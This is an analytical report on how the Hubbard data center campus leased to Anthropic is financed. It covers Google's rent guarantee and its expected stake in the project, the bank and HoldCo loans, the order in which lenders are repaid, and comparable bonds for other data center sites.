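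A fall in revenue could also cut off new funding. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought the $26 billion of privately sold shares. They would be less able to do this again in a slump that had cut their own sales.

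The Hubbard leases would probably be among the last that Anthropic gave up. Its most flexible large contract is with SpaceX, from which it rents computing for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, and the Hubbard leases are long-term. If Anthropic ran moderately short of cash, it could therefore still pay the Hubbard rent in full.

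On this evidence, a grade around BB+ looks reasonable for Anthropic's promise to make payments into the 2040s. Anthropic will very likely be able to pay when the first buildings open in late 2027 and early 2028. Its ability to pay is less certain in the 2030s, when most of a 20-year debt on the campus would still be outstanding and Anthropic would depend on revenue from products that do not yet exist.

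### Why the chips have their own financing

Broadcom, which develops TPU chips with Google, would support the separate financing for the chips at Hubbard, The Energy Mag reported. The amount is not public, but an earlier deal shows how such support can work. A company created for that deal borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

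The main part of that debt relies on Broadcom's credit and pays 5.75% interest. A junior part of about $4.4 billion exposes investors directly to Anthropic, which needed the KBRA rating for this part. 许 put the junior part's yield at about 8.5%. In October, banks were preparing a further $60 billion for chips, with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026).

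Broadcom has separately agreed to let Anthropic pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes. As Rijo described, the notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic issued the full amount at once and paid nothing back for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. In the early years, the notes would leave Anthropic more cash for other bills, including the rent at Hubbard. Later, repaying them could leave less cash for that rent, unless Broadcom converted them into shares.

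Lending against chips carries different risks from lending against a building. Chips arrive finished, so the lender takes on little construction risk, and it can move them to another data center if Anthropic stops paying. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the lender needs to be repaid soon. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub. A building takes years to finish and cannot be moved, but it can house several generations of chips. If one 20-year loan covered both, the chips securing it would be worthless long before the loan ended.

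Separate financing also lets Anthropic choose its chips later. Its stated strategy is to secure data center space early and put off the larger spending on chips. This creates a risk for the Hubbard lenders, because Anthropic will need new chip financing several times during a 20-year lease. If it cannot get that financing, it will owe rent on buildings that are empty or full of outdated chips, and will have to pay it with money from its other sites.

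## What does Google guarantee, and what does it get in return?

Google has promised to pay some of Anthropic's rent and electricity bills at Hubbard if Anthropic does not. Neither company has published the contract, and Bloomberg's report differs from those in The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times on exactly what Google guarantees. In return, Google expects to get a fifth of the project, and the campus will use Google's chips.

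### How the guarantee works

Google guarantees Anthropic's four leases and its contract to buy electricity from the on-site plant, according to Dunya News' *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary of the Journal's report. If Google guaranteed only the rent, a default by Anthropic would leave the plant without income to repay its share of the debt.

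Google has to pay only if Anthropic defaults on the lease. Default normally means that the tenant has gone bankrupt, or has missed a payment and not made it up within a set number of days. A tenant is not in default if the lease allows it to stop paying. For example, if the power plant broke down and the lease let Anthropic withhold rent until it was repaired, Google would owe nothing.

Google's guarantee is also limited to the lowest amount the banks would accept. This detail is less certain than the others, because 第一财经 attributed it to only one of the people who described the deal. But a limit is consistent with the sums involved. Judging roughly from the size of the debt, Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year, or $40 billion over 20 years. Alphabet's signed guarantees for all data centers totaled $48 billion at the end of September 2026. Hubbard is one of several sites, so Google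 has almost certainly not guaranteed every payment there.

Google could have limited its promise by capping the total, covering only part of each payment, or ending the guarantee before the leases end. The banks mainly need enough income to repay their loan, so they had little reason to insist that Google guarantee the owners' profit. They also had little reason to insist that it cover fuel costs, since a plant with no customer would burn little gas.

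The guarantee takes effect only when the data center is finished. Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*, and 董 both attribute this to the August 5 Financial Times report. The first building is due in October 2027, so the banks could not call on Google for at least a year after agreeing to lend. It is unclear whether the guarantee will start building by building or only when the whole campus is ready. Building by building seems more likely because there are four separate leases. It would also be much better for the lenders, since the fourth building may not open until 2029.

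After a default, Alphabet could probably take over the lease and either use the building itself or sublet it, based on the general terms for such guarantees in its second-quarter report (Alphabet, 2026). Those terms also let it end its obligation with a single termination payment, under certain conditions or after a set period. The other side may then owe it some cash or shares in return.

These rights make the guarantee less risky for Google than it would be for a bank or an insurer, because Google needs data centers. At the end of June, Alphabet had signed leases worth $85.2 billion that had not yet begun, most of them for data centers. By the end of September the figure was $130.5 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic failed while computing capacity was still scarce, Google could move into Hubbard and use the space it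 was paying for. But if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Google would not need the space either and would still be paying for it.

### Does Google guarantee the rent or the debt?

In August, Bloomberg reported that Google had agreed to guarantee the senior debt, according to The Next Web. That would be a much larger promise than the rent guarantee in the Journal's report, which would cover the tenant's failure to pay. Google would have to pay the lenders if the borrower couldn't, and the borrower can run out of money for many reasons unrelated to the tenant.

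In the invented data center example from the first section, a bank lends $75 million at 6% to a project company whose tenant will pay $9 million a year in rent. The table compares a guarantee of the rent that starts when the building is finished with a guarantee of the debt that starts when the bank signs.

| What goes wrong | Guarantee of the rent, from completion | Guarantee of the debt, from signing |
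|---|---|---|
| Work stops for good after the bank has paid out $40m, and the site sells for $10m | Bank loses $30m | Guarantor pays the missing $30m |
| The building opens a year late, with the loan fully drawn | Bank is owed $4.5m of interest and has no one else to ask for it | Guarantor pays the $4.5m |
| The tenant goes bankrupt after moving in | Guarantor pays the $9m of yearly rent, which covers the interest | Guarantor pays the $4.5m of yearly interest |
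| The tenant pays in full, but the company cannot refinance when the loan falls due | Bank is not repaid on time | Guarantor repays the $75m |

The two promises protect the bank equally well only if the tenant goes bankrupt after moving in. Until the building is finished, only the guarantee of the debt protects the bank.

The evidence favors a guarantee of the rent and power payments. The Journal's sources gave specific details, including the number of leases, while Bloomberg made only a single general statement. The Financial Times expected the bonds that would replace the bank loan to get a junk rating. Rating agencies normally give a fully guaranteed bond the same grade as its guarantor, so a bond that Google fully guaranteed would not be junk. Bloomberg also reported that Nexus might sell high-yield, or junk, bonds to repay the banks.

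Journalists often describe a guarantee of rent as a guarantee of debt, because the rent repays the debt. Bloomberg wrote that Google had backstopped debt payments at several other data centers. AskFuzz likewise described Google as ready to repay bondholders at several sites leased by the computing company Fluidstack. Epoch AI, a research institute, instead described support that applies only if Fluidstack stops paying. Alphabet's filing is closer to Epoch AI's version, since it includes a right to take over the lease, which makes sense only if the guarantee is tied to that lease.

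The most likely explanation for the difference between the two reports is that Google guarantees enough of Anthropic's payments to cover the senior debt once the campus is running, and that Bloomberg's sources described this loosely. Bloomberg could still be right about Hubbard. Its report came out on August 20, two weeks after the Financial Times' account, and the banks might have won better terms in the final negotiations. Google might also have guaranteed the bank loan but not the bonds meant to replace it, which would explain the junk rating. But Google would then have taken on construction risk for the banks while refusing it for the bondholders, and neither Bloomberg nor the Financial Times reported such an arrangement.

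### Alphabet's credit in place of Anthropic's

Google's guarantee puts Alphabet's credit behind payments owed by a company rated BB+. Alphabet's rating, which Tolomia describes only as investment grade, is near the top of that range. In 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below the highest grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, two steps below.

Alphabet has since borrowed heavily, with the face value of its long-term debt rising from $49 billion to $101 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors still lent to it cheaply. In the first quarter it sold $20 billion of dollar bonds with an average interest rate of 4.80% and an average term of 15 years, about as long as its longest data center guarantees.

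Suppose that Anthropic has a one-in-fifty chance of failing in a given year and Alphabet has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Without a guarantee, the lender has a one-in-fifty chance of losing its income that year. If Alphabet guarantees all the payments, the income stops only if both companies fail. The chance of that would be one in 50,000 if their failures were unrelated. In practice they are related, since a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both. But even if Alphabet could fail only in a year when Anthropic also failed, the chance would be one in a thousand.

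Alphabet could easily afford the payments at Hubbard. Its revenue in the second quarter was $119.8 billion, so $2 billion is about a day and a half of sales. At the end of June it held about $162 billion in cash and securities, excluding its shares in SpaceX, which it could not yet freely sell. However, the guarantee may last for 15 years, and Alphabet's other obligations are growing quickly. In June it had $707 billion of long-term purchase commitments, mostly for equipment. By Sean's calculation, it spent about $4.8 billion more on its business in the first nine months of 2026 than the business brought in. Lenders therefore have reason to keep checking Alphabet's finances, although these figures do not make it a weak guarantor.

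The structure could move part of Anthropic's credit risk toward Google but leave the construction, power and remaining project risks with others, as BTW Media wrote in July. Colliander cites a stronger claim from the research service Global Data Center Hub, which argued that Hubbard's banks price the debt based on Google's balance sheet and that Anthropic's credit matters only as the trigger for the guarantee. That is roughly right for a finished campus but wrong for one under construction, because the construction and power risks remain.

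### A fifth of the project

Reuters and CNBC reported that Google expected to receive about 20% of the data center and power project in exchange for its support. The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's August account does not mention the stake. Google may have received it when the banks signed, or the parties may have changed the terms.

If Anthropic pays $2 billion a year beyond fuel and running costs, and debt payments take $1.5 billion of that, the owners keep $500 million a year. Google's one-fifth stake would earn $100 million of that. An investor who wanted a 15% yearly return for the risk would pay about $470 million today for 20 such yearly payments, with the first arriving in three years. This is a rough estimate, and the true value could easily be half or double, because a small change in the rent or the interest rate greatly changes what is left for the owners. For example, if Anthropic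 paid 10% less, Google's share would fall by 40%.

The $470 million can be compared with Alphabet's estimate of the fair value of its data center guarantees, which is roughly what it would have to pay another company to take them over. At the end of 2025, Alphabet recorded a liability of $69 million on $16.9 billion of guarantees. Six months later, the liability had risen by $746 million to $815 million, on $43.8 billion of guarantees.

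Only $77 million of that increase appeared as a loss in Alphabet's income statement. Alphabet did not explain the other $669 million, but the most likely reason is that it received something of similar value when it signed the new guarantees, such as shares, fees or orders for its chips. The new guarantees added about $26.8 billion to the total, so $669 million is about 2.5 cents per dollar guaranteed. At that rate, a $15 billion guarantee at Hubbard would be worth about $375 million. The stake therefore looks like reasonable, perhaps slightly generous, payment for the guarantee, although both estimates are too rough to show that Google got a bargain.

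The stake also gives Google a reason to want the campus built. Google owes nothing under its guarantee if construction fails, but it would lose its shares. That loss would be small, since Google apparently gets the shares in exchange for its guarantee rather than cash.

A 20% stake should also let Google support $15 billion of the project's borrowing without adding it to Alphabet's reported debt. Alphabet's balance sheet excludes companies that it partly owns or whose obligations it guarantees if it does not direct their most important activities. Nexus, the developer at Hubbard, would presumably keep control.

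### A site filled with Google's chips

The chips are probably worth far more to Google than its share of the project. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as Google's way of selling its TPUs in competition with Nvidia, the market leader. An AI company that wants TPUs outside Google's own data centers needs a building to put them in, and a young company may not be able to lease one without a guarantor. Google removes that obstacle for customers that choose its chips by guaranteeing their rent.

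Anthropic's earlier $35 billion chip deal paid for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, according to Epoch AI. At that price, filling the Hubbard campus would cost about $40 billion if 1.2 gigawatts were available there. Google would share that money with Broadcom and the companies that manufacture the chips, and Anthropic might spread the purchases over several years. But even a 5% profit on $40 billion would be $2 billion, about four times the estimated value of the stake.

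Not all of this profit depends on the guarantee. Anthropic had already agreed to use large numbers of TPUs and would probably have installed many of them elsewhere if the Hubbard deal had failed. The guarantee helps Google make the sale earlier and with more certainty, since Anthropic is so short of computing power that it might otherwise have taken whatever chips were available first.

The choice of chips also makes the guarantee safer for Google. If Google had to take over the leases, it would get buildings designed for its own equipment. It would not automatically get the chips, because they are financed separately and those lenders would have their own claim. But Google could buy the chips from the lenders more easily than most companies, since it already runs its own services on TPUs.

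### Google as an investor in Anthropic

Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023, when it paid $300 million for about 10%. It invested another $2 billion soon afterwards, and in April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion more. Forkast put Google's stake at roughly 14% when the Hubbard guarantee became public in July.

Alphabet appears to have paid about half of the $40 billion by the end of June. In its accounts, it lists $20 billion of future funding for a private company, conditional on operational and financial milestones through 2030. Alphabet does not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic. The original cost of Alphabet's private holdings also rose by $19.2 billion in the first half of the year, close to the other half of the commitment. Rijo found that Google can tie a larger amount, $30 billion, to revenue targets, so the two filings may count the installments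 differently.

Google could also buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the public offering price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* reported in November. Any such purchase would reduce how much Anthropic could draw from a separate financing facility. The option therefore partly let Google choose when and in what form to provide money, and would not have added the full $10 billion to its total support.

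In June, Alphabet valued its private holdings at $124.3 billion, most of it in one company, almost certainly Anthropic. SpaceX, its other very large holding, is listed and appears separately in the accounts. Such a large stake in Anthropic gave Google a reason to support Hubbard even if the guarantee alone had been a poor deal. Anthropic cannot sell services without the computers to run them, and a campus of this size could bring in a lot of revenue. If the extra capacity raised the value of a $100 billion holding by 1%, Google would gain $1 billion.

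Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing, so some of the money it invests in Anthropic comes back as sales. This makes it hard to judge any one contract separately, because Google might accept a low price for the guarantee if it expects to earn more from chips or its Anthropic shares.

Google would lose these benefits just when it had to pay under the guarantee. That would happen only if Anthropic defaulted, and by then Google's shares in Anthropic would have lost most of their value and Anthropic, a major chip customer, would have stopped buying. Insurers usually avoid this problem by spreading their risks over many unrelated customers. The guarantee adds to a risk Google already had, although the Anthropic shares are a much larger part of that risk.

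### What Alphabet discloses

Alphabet reports its total guarantees every quarter. According to Dina, the total for data center rent was $6.5 billion in September 2025. The table shows how it has grown since, along with separate guarantees that help suppliers order power equipment. The 2025 figure for power equipment comes from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's annual accounts.

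| | Data center guarantees | Power equipment guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $16.9bn | $5.7bn |
| June 30, 2026 | $43.8bn | $7.6bn |
| September 30, 2026 | $48.0bn | $22.8bn |

The data center figures are the most Alphabet could have to pay if every tenant it covers defaulted, and they fall as tenants pay their rent. Alphabet treats these guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays a debt. It estimates their value from the chance of default and what it could recover, so the liability it records is much smaller than the maximum. Changes in that value count toward its profit or loss, so its profit could fall if tenants became more likely to default, even before any of them missed a payment.

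The Hubbard guarantee is probably not one of the power equipment guarantees, even though the project includes a power plant. Those guarantees mainly support equipment for electricity that Alphabet plans to buy, and at Hubbard the buyer is Anthropic. Sean says some of the data center guarantees also cover a tenant's power bill, which matches the Hubbard terms.

Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants it covers, so no one can identify the Hubbard guarantee in its accounts with certainty. The banks and Nexus were completing their deal in July and August, but Alphabet's total signed data center guarantees rose by only $4.2 billion between June and September. A new $15 billion guarantee could be part of that increase only if others had fallen by almost $11 billion, which is unlikely in three months.

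Google may have signed the Hubbard guarantee before the end of June, in which case the $43.8 billion already includes it. It may also have guaranteed much less than $15 billion. But a guarantee of $4.2 billion over 15 years would cover only $280 million a year, less than a third of the interest on the bank debt at 6%, and the banks would probably have wanted more.

A third figure in Alphabet's September accounts fits better. Besides the guarantees it had signed, Alphabet had promised $27.7 billion of future ones. Crux AI, its computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone, accounted for $10 billion of that, leaving $17.7 billion for other projects. That remainder could well include a guarantee that starts only when the buildings are finished, and one of about $15 billion would just fit. If so, it should move into the signed total as the Hubbard buildings open, from late 2027.

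## Who lent the $16 billion, and who is repaid first?

Banks supply more than nine tenths of the project's debt. By August 19, 2026, Nexus had arranged a bridge loan of about $14 billion and a revolving credit facility from a group led by Morgan Stanley. It had also arranged a holding company (HoldCo) loan of about $1.3 billion from Eagle Point and other investors. A HoldCo loan goes to a parent of the company that owns the project. The owners have also invested their own money but have not published the amount.

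### The size of each layer

| Layer | Who provides it | Reported size | Place in the order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | About $14bn | First |
| Revolving credit facility | The same group of banks | About $1bn, by subtraction | First, probably on equal terms with the bridge loan |
| HoldCo loan | Eagle Point and other investors | About $1.3bn | After every debt of the project company |
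| Equity | Transition Equity Partners and any other owners | Not public | Last |

These debts add up to $16.3 billion, slightly more than the roughly $16 billion that Bloomberg reported for the whole package. Rounding could explain the gap, since $14.7 billion from the banks and $1.3 billion from the HoldCo investors would total exactly $16 billion. The package can't include much equity, because the debt accounts for roughly the full amount.

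Octus reported a bridge loan of roughly $15 billion from banks. According to The Energy Mag, CNBC split the same sum into a $14 billion bridge loan and a credit facility. CNBC's version is probably more accurate because it is later and more detailed.

Nexus will spend the bridge loan on construction but has not said what the revolving facility is for. A project company typically uses such a facility to pay bills that arrive before the next installment of its main loan, or to back letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay a supplier, such as a pipeline company, if the project company does not. If the facility stays undrawn, Nexus will owe about $15.3 billion in total at the end of construction, and the bank debt it has to refinance will be closer to $14 billion than $15 billion.

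Eagle Point's share of the HoldCo loan is also uncertain. In their accounts of Bloomberg's report, The Next Web and 金融界 both first described Eagle Point as lending about $1.3 billion, then as the largest single investor in a loan of that size. The second description is almost certainly right, because it came from a person familiar with the deal and, according to w.media, Eagle Point called itself "a lead investor". Keeping the whole loan would also have put about 9% of the money Eagle Point manages into one unfinished campus. The other investors have not identified themselves.

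The size of the equity is harder to estimate. The owners have contributed about $1.8 billion if debt covers 90% of the cost of the first phase, or about $4.1 billion if it covers 80%. Some of that may not be cash. Lenders often count land at its appraised value, and the Hubbard land must have become far more valuable once Anthropic agreed to rent buildings on it. Google's expected stake of about 20% seems to be payment for its guarantee, so the other owners would have to provide whatever cash the project needs.

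The HoldCo loan probably replaces some of that cash. Banks normally lend up to a set share of a project's cost, and the owners provide the rest. The owners can borrow part of the rest through a holding company, which uses the money to buy shares in the project company. The banks can then treat the $1.3 billion much like equity, because the HoldCo lenders have no claim on the project company. Transition and the other owners still have to repay the loan, but they keep shares they would otherwise have had to sell.

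### The banks and their terms

Proximo's *Nexus plans $15bn US data centre financing* (2026) names Morgan Stanley as the lead banker, and journalists have named no other bank. The other banks and the amount each agreed to lend remain undisclosed, as do the bridge loan's maturity and interest rate. BTW Media listed the maturity and rate among the open terms around August 1, and later accounts of the deal do not give them.

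A larger bridge loan from the same year shows how banks divide such sums. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, borrowed $40 billion, mainly to invest in OpenAI. According to 9fin, a news service that covers debt markets, five banks underwrote the loan, meaning they promised the whole sum themselves. They then asked other banks to take on about $5 billion each, and planned to offer the loan more widely later. If five banks had underwritten the Hubbard loans in equal shares, each would have started with $3 billion. The actual number of banks could be quite different, and the group may have changed since August as members passed on parts of the debt.

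Banks have good reason to share loans of this size. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centers will need just over $900 billion of financing a year by 2028. For comparison, S&P 500 companies together spent about $950 billion on capital investment in 2024. Morgan Stanley earns fees from such financings, so it has a reason to estimate high, but even half the estimated amount would be too much for banks to keep on their own books.

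The SoftBank loan lasts 364 days, and the whole principal is due on the last day. If the Hubbard bridge loan had the same term and began in mid-August 2026, it would fall due in mid-August 2027, before the first building's expected completion on October 29, 2027. Nexus would have to repay $14 billion before receiving any rent, and could do so only with new borrowing. The banks expected bonds or other loans to replace theirs within months, so a short term may have seemed acceptable to them. Nexus had more reason to want a longer loan or a right to extend it. SoftBank is also a large company with many other assets, so its loan is weak evidence of the term a first-time developer would get.

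There is better evidence for the cost of the HoldCo loan, but only enough to estimate a range. Before Anthropic's lease was public, Eagle Point was charging Nexus about 14.7%. In Anthropic's $35 billion chip financing, junior investors without a guarantee got 8.5%, and The Paypers reported that they paid 98 or 99 cents for each dollar of debt. The HoldCo loan is probably safer than Eagle Point's first loan, because the campus now has a tenant, but probably riskier than the junior chip debt, because most of the campus has not been built yet. At rates between those two, interest on $1.3 billion would be $110 million to $190 million a year.

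### Where each dollar of rent goes

The borrower of the bank loans is probably Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC, the registered owner of the buildings. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records show that the tenant is not funding construction of the first building. The HoldCo loan went to another Nexus subsidiary. This could be Nexus Apex Holdings, which borrowed from Eagle Point earlier, but the published accounts do not name the subsidiary.

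The loan agreements are private too. In a typical project financing with a HoldCo loan, the tenant's money would move through the two companies like this:

1. Anthropic pays its rent and power charges into an account that the senior lenders control.
2. The project company pays its running costs, including fuel, repairs, insurance and property tax.
3. It pays interest and fees on the senior debt, which would be the bank loans or the bonds that replace them.
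4. It repays any senior principal that is due. On a bridge loan there is usually none until the last day.
5. It tops up a reserve account, which often holds enough for six months of senior debt payments.
6. If the project is earning comfortably more than its senior debt payments, the lenders allow the project company to send the remaining cash up to the holding company.
7. The holding company pays interest on the HoldCo loan, and repays part of the principal if its agreement requires that.
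8. The owners take what is left.

The sixth step can stop payments to the HoldCo investors even when the project has cash. Suppose again that Anthropic pays $2 billion a year beyond fuel and running costs. Suppose also that the project company has replaced the bank loans with $15 billion of 20-year debt at 6.5%. The company would then owe the senior lenders about $1.36 billion a year in interest and principal. Interest on a HoldCo loan at 12% would add $0.16 billion a year.

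The senior lenders in this example let cash leave the project company only if its income is at least 1.2 times the senior payments. The table shows who gets the money in a normal year and in two worse ones, assuming the reserve account is already full and nobody draws on it.

| | Income of $2.0bn | Income of $1.5bn | Income of $1.2bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders | $1.36bn | $1.36bn | $1.20bn |
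| Kept in the project company | nothing | $0.14bn | nothing |
| HoldCo investors | $0.16bn | nothing | nothing |
| Owners | $0.48bn | nothing | nothing |

With income of $1.5 billion, the project company has almost enough cash left after the senior payments to cover the HoldCo interest. But its income is only 1.1 times the senior payments, so that cash stays in the project company as extra protection for the senior lenders. In this example, the HoldCo investors stop getting paid when income falls by 18%, while the senior lenders get everything they are owed until it falls by 32%. A six-month reserve of $680 million would cover the $160 million annual shortfall in the last column for about four years.

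The senior debt may not require yearly repayments of principal. Octus reported in June that another data center developer, Yondr, was preparing a bond that would repay no principal until it matured. If Nexus sold similar bonds, its senior payments would fall to about $975 million a year. The HoldCo investors would then have a much larger cushion, but the full $15 billion would still rank ahead of them when the bonds fell due.

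Google's guarantee may not help the HoldCo investors much. It probably covers only enough of Anthropic's payments to service the senior debt, in which case Google's money would run out at the fourth step. This fits Bloomberg's report, which linked the guarantee to the senior debt but not to the HoldCo loan.

During construction, a holding company often pays interest from a part of the loan set aside for it, or adds the interest to the debt. At 12%, adding the interest for 18 months would turn $1.3 billion of debt into about $1.54 billion before the holding company had received any money from the campus.

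### Why the HoldCo loan ranks behind every project debt

Bloomberg described Eagle Point's loan as mezzanine debt, while Eagle Point called it a HoldCo loan. Both terms fit, because lending to a holding company is one way to make a loan that ranks behind the senior lenders but ahead of the owners for repayment.

The holding company owns shares in the company that owns the campus. A shareholder is entitled only to what is left after the campus company has paid all its creditors. Because the holding company cannot pass on more than it receives, its lenders are repaid after the banks, the tax office, the gas supplier and any unpaid electrician.

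Suppose the project fails and the campus sells for $15.5 billion. The project company owes $15 billion to its senior lenders and $400 million to suppliers who have no claim on particular assets. Another lender, who ranks behind the senior lenders, is owed $1.3 billion. If that lender made a mezzanine loan secured by a second mortgage on the campus, it would get the remaining $500 million and the suppliers would get nothing. If it made a HoldCo loan instead, the suppliers would collect their $400 million first, leaving $100 million for the holding company to repay the lender.

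New borrowing by the project company would also rank ahead of the HoldCo loan. If Nexus drew $1 billion from its credit facility to cover a cost overrun, that $1 billion would be repaid before the HoldCo investors. Replacing the bank loans with a larger sum in bonds could also put more debt ahead of them. Lenders in their position normally demand limits on how much the project company can borrow. Eagle Point probably has such limits, but the terms are not public.

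HoldCo lenders usually also take a pledge over shares. After a default, they can seize the shares and become owners of the project, with all its debts still in place. That right is valuable if the campus is worth more than the project company owes. It may also help the banks, because new owners with $1.3 billion at stake would have a reason to put in more money and finish the buildings.

The arrangement suits the senior lenders because they do not have to share their mortgage with Eagle Point or negotiate with a second secured lender inside the project company. Buyers of the later bonds would get the same benefit. Nexus pays a higher interest rate on the HoldCo loan in return, but that loan is only a twelfth of the debt. Adding two percentage points to its rate would cost $26 million a year, while cutting the rate on $15 billion of senior debt by 0.2 points would save $30 million a year.

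### How the deal closed in August

The banks seemed close to signing at the end of July. According to Newsquawk, the Wall Street Journal reported on July 30 that the companies could announce the deal that day. On July 31 Proximo still described the deal as in advanced talks, and around August 1 BTW Media noted that nobody had disclosed a signed agreement.

The August 5 newsletter *8.5.26* (datacenterfervor, 2026) listed a Financial Times article headlined "Banks to offload $15bn of debt for Anthropic data centre backed by Google". Colliander and 董 both reported from the article that refinancing would follow once Nexus had drawn the loans. The banks had therefore probably not paid out the full sum by August 5, and may not have signed, although the headline suggests they already held the debt.

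Eagle Point announced the HoldCo loan two weeks later, in a statement reported by August 19. The firm said the loan completed the financing of the first phase and allowed Nexus to make its final investment decision. Bloomberg reported that the mezzanine part had recently closed. Nexus' chief executive, Ivan Van der Walt, said Eagle Point had helped complete the financing "at a critical moment", which suggests that the banks would not lend until Nexus had raised the last $1.3 billion.

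Jennifer Powers of Eagle Point called it remarkable that Nexus had reached the decision in less than a year. That timing is right if counted from Eagle Point's first work on a loan, around September 2025. The project is older, since Nexus had a preliminary water agreement for the campus in June 2025.

The statement is also the best evidence that the banks had signed. Nexus could hardly have called its financing complete without a binding promise of the other $15 billion, and Eagle Point's investors would have taken a large risk by funding part of a campus that nobody had agreed to finish. In project finance, lenders usually make their loans conditional on each other and sign at about the same time. The banks therefore most likely signed between July 31 and August 19, although neither they nor Nexus appears to have announced a date.

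The lenders also seem to have been satisfied with the project's permits. Lenders normally want the main permits in place before they commit. The same issue of datacenterfervor listed a Reuters report that the governor of Texas had ordered a pause on new data center approvals until an audit was finished. Two weeks after the order, Eagle Point still described the first phase as fully financed, so it probably believed the pause did not threaten those buildings.

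It is less clear when Nexus began drawing on the bank loans. Banks often require a developer to spend its owners' money first, and here that would probably include the HoldCo loan. If Nexus spends the $16.3 billion evenly over the 30 months to early 2029, it needs about $540 million a month. The HoldCo loan alone would then last until about the end of October 2026, and any unspent equity would extend that. Nexus may instead have drawn a large sum from the banks in August to pay for generators or to repay Eagle Point's earlier loans. In either case, it would not have needed close to the full $14 billion in the first few months.

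## How much does a strong guarantor lower the cost of borrowing?

Google's guarantee will probably save the Hubbard project $140 million to $280 million a year in interest once long-term bonds replace the bank loans. This is a rough estimate based on the prices of other data center bonds, because the interest rate on the Hubbard bridge loan is not public and Nexus has not yet sold the bonds. The guarantee also lets Nexus borrow more than it otherwise could, and the evidence for that is clearer.

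Data center bonds with Google's backing paid between 6.2% and 7.75% from October 2025 to April 2026, while Alphabet paid an average of 4.80% on the dollar bonds it sold in early 2026. Investors were still charging for risks that Google had not taken on. Sean makes the stronger claim that lenders price debt with Google's backing on Alphabet's credit instead of the tenant's, but this is not fully true, because the debt would then cost about as much as Alphabet's own.

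### Google's guarantees at other sites

By April 2026, Google had guaranteed the rent at five or more other sites leased to Fluidstack, which had no credit rating.

In one of the earliest guarantees, Google promised to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf campus, and soon added $1.4 billion, as The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025) reported. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 14% of TeraWulf. TeraWulf's shares rose nearly 60% on the day the companies announced the first lease, so Google's promise probably made its warrants much more valuable.

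Google also held warrants in Cipher, a bitcoin mining company that was building the Barber Lake data center in Texas. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's rent there and later another $333 million, according to The Block's *Cipher Mining lands full-site Fluidstack lease, moves to raise $333 million*. It guaranteed $1.3 billion at Abernathy, also in Texas, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*.

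At all three sites, the guarantee was about the same size as the bonds. Google seems to have based its guarantee on the debt rather than the rent, which was much larger. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack had agreed to pay $6.7 billion over the first ten years, about twice what Google guaranteed, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. If Google followed the same practice at Hubbard, it guaranteed around $15 billion.

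The law firm Cahill (2025), which worked on the Barber Lake sale, said that Alphabet backed the notes themselves, although Google had guaranteed the lease. This supports the view that Bloomberg's sources also described the Hubbard guarantee loosely.

Google pledged its Cipher warrants to the bondholders as extra security until Barber Lake was finished, according to The Energy Mag's *Cipher Plans $1.4B Debt Offering to Fund Texas HPC Data Center* (2025). It did the same with its TeraWulf warrants at Lake Mariner. The warrants were weak protection because a developer's shares would probably fall if its main construction project went wrong.

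The closest match to Hubbard is River Bend, the developer Hut 8's campus in Louisiana. Fluidstack's lease there is part of its partnership with Anthropic, according to Oladimeji's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25bn to Fund AI Campus* (2026). Google guarantees the rent and related costs that the lease passes on to the tenant, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) reported that the guarantee lasts for the 15-year base term. Hut 8 said the financing did not dilute its shareholders, which suggests that Google took no shares this time.

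Nexus has no listed shares to offer, which may be why Google expects a fifth of the Hubbard project itself.

### What developers paid for their debt

The table below lists twelve bond sales, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Some developers published their own terms. Fleet Data Centers (2026) announced a sale in February for a site in Reno, Nevada, and another sale in May. Hut 8 (2026) published terms for River Bend and later for Beacon Point in Texas. Cahill published the terms for Abernathy.

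The evidence is weakest for an Austin site leased to a unit of SoftBank, because it comes from an unsigned market summary. *Data-Center Developer Sells $999M 9% Junk Bonds for 50MW SoftBank-Leased Facility* called 9% the highest rate for such a deal that year, so the sale probably came before a costlier one in September 2026.

| Developer and site | Tenant | Guarantor of the rent | Amount | Rating | Interest rate | Date |
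|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Google | $3.2bn | BB | 7.75% | October 2025 |
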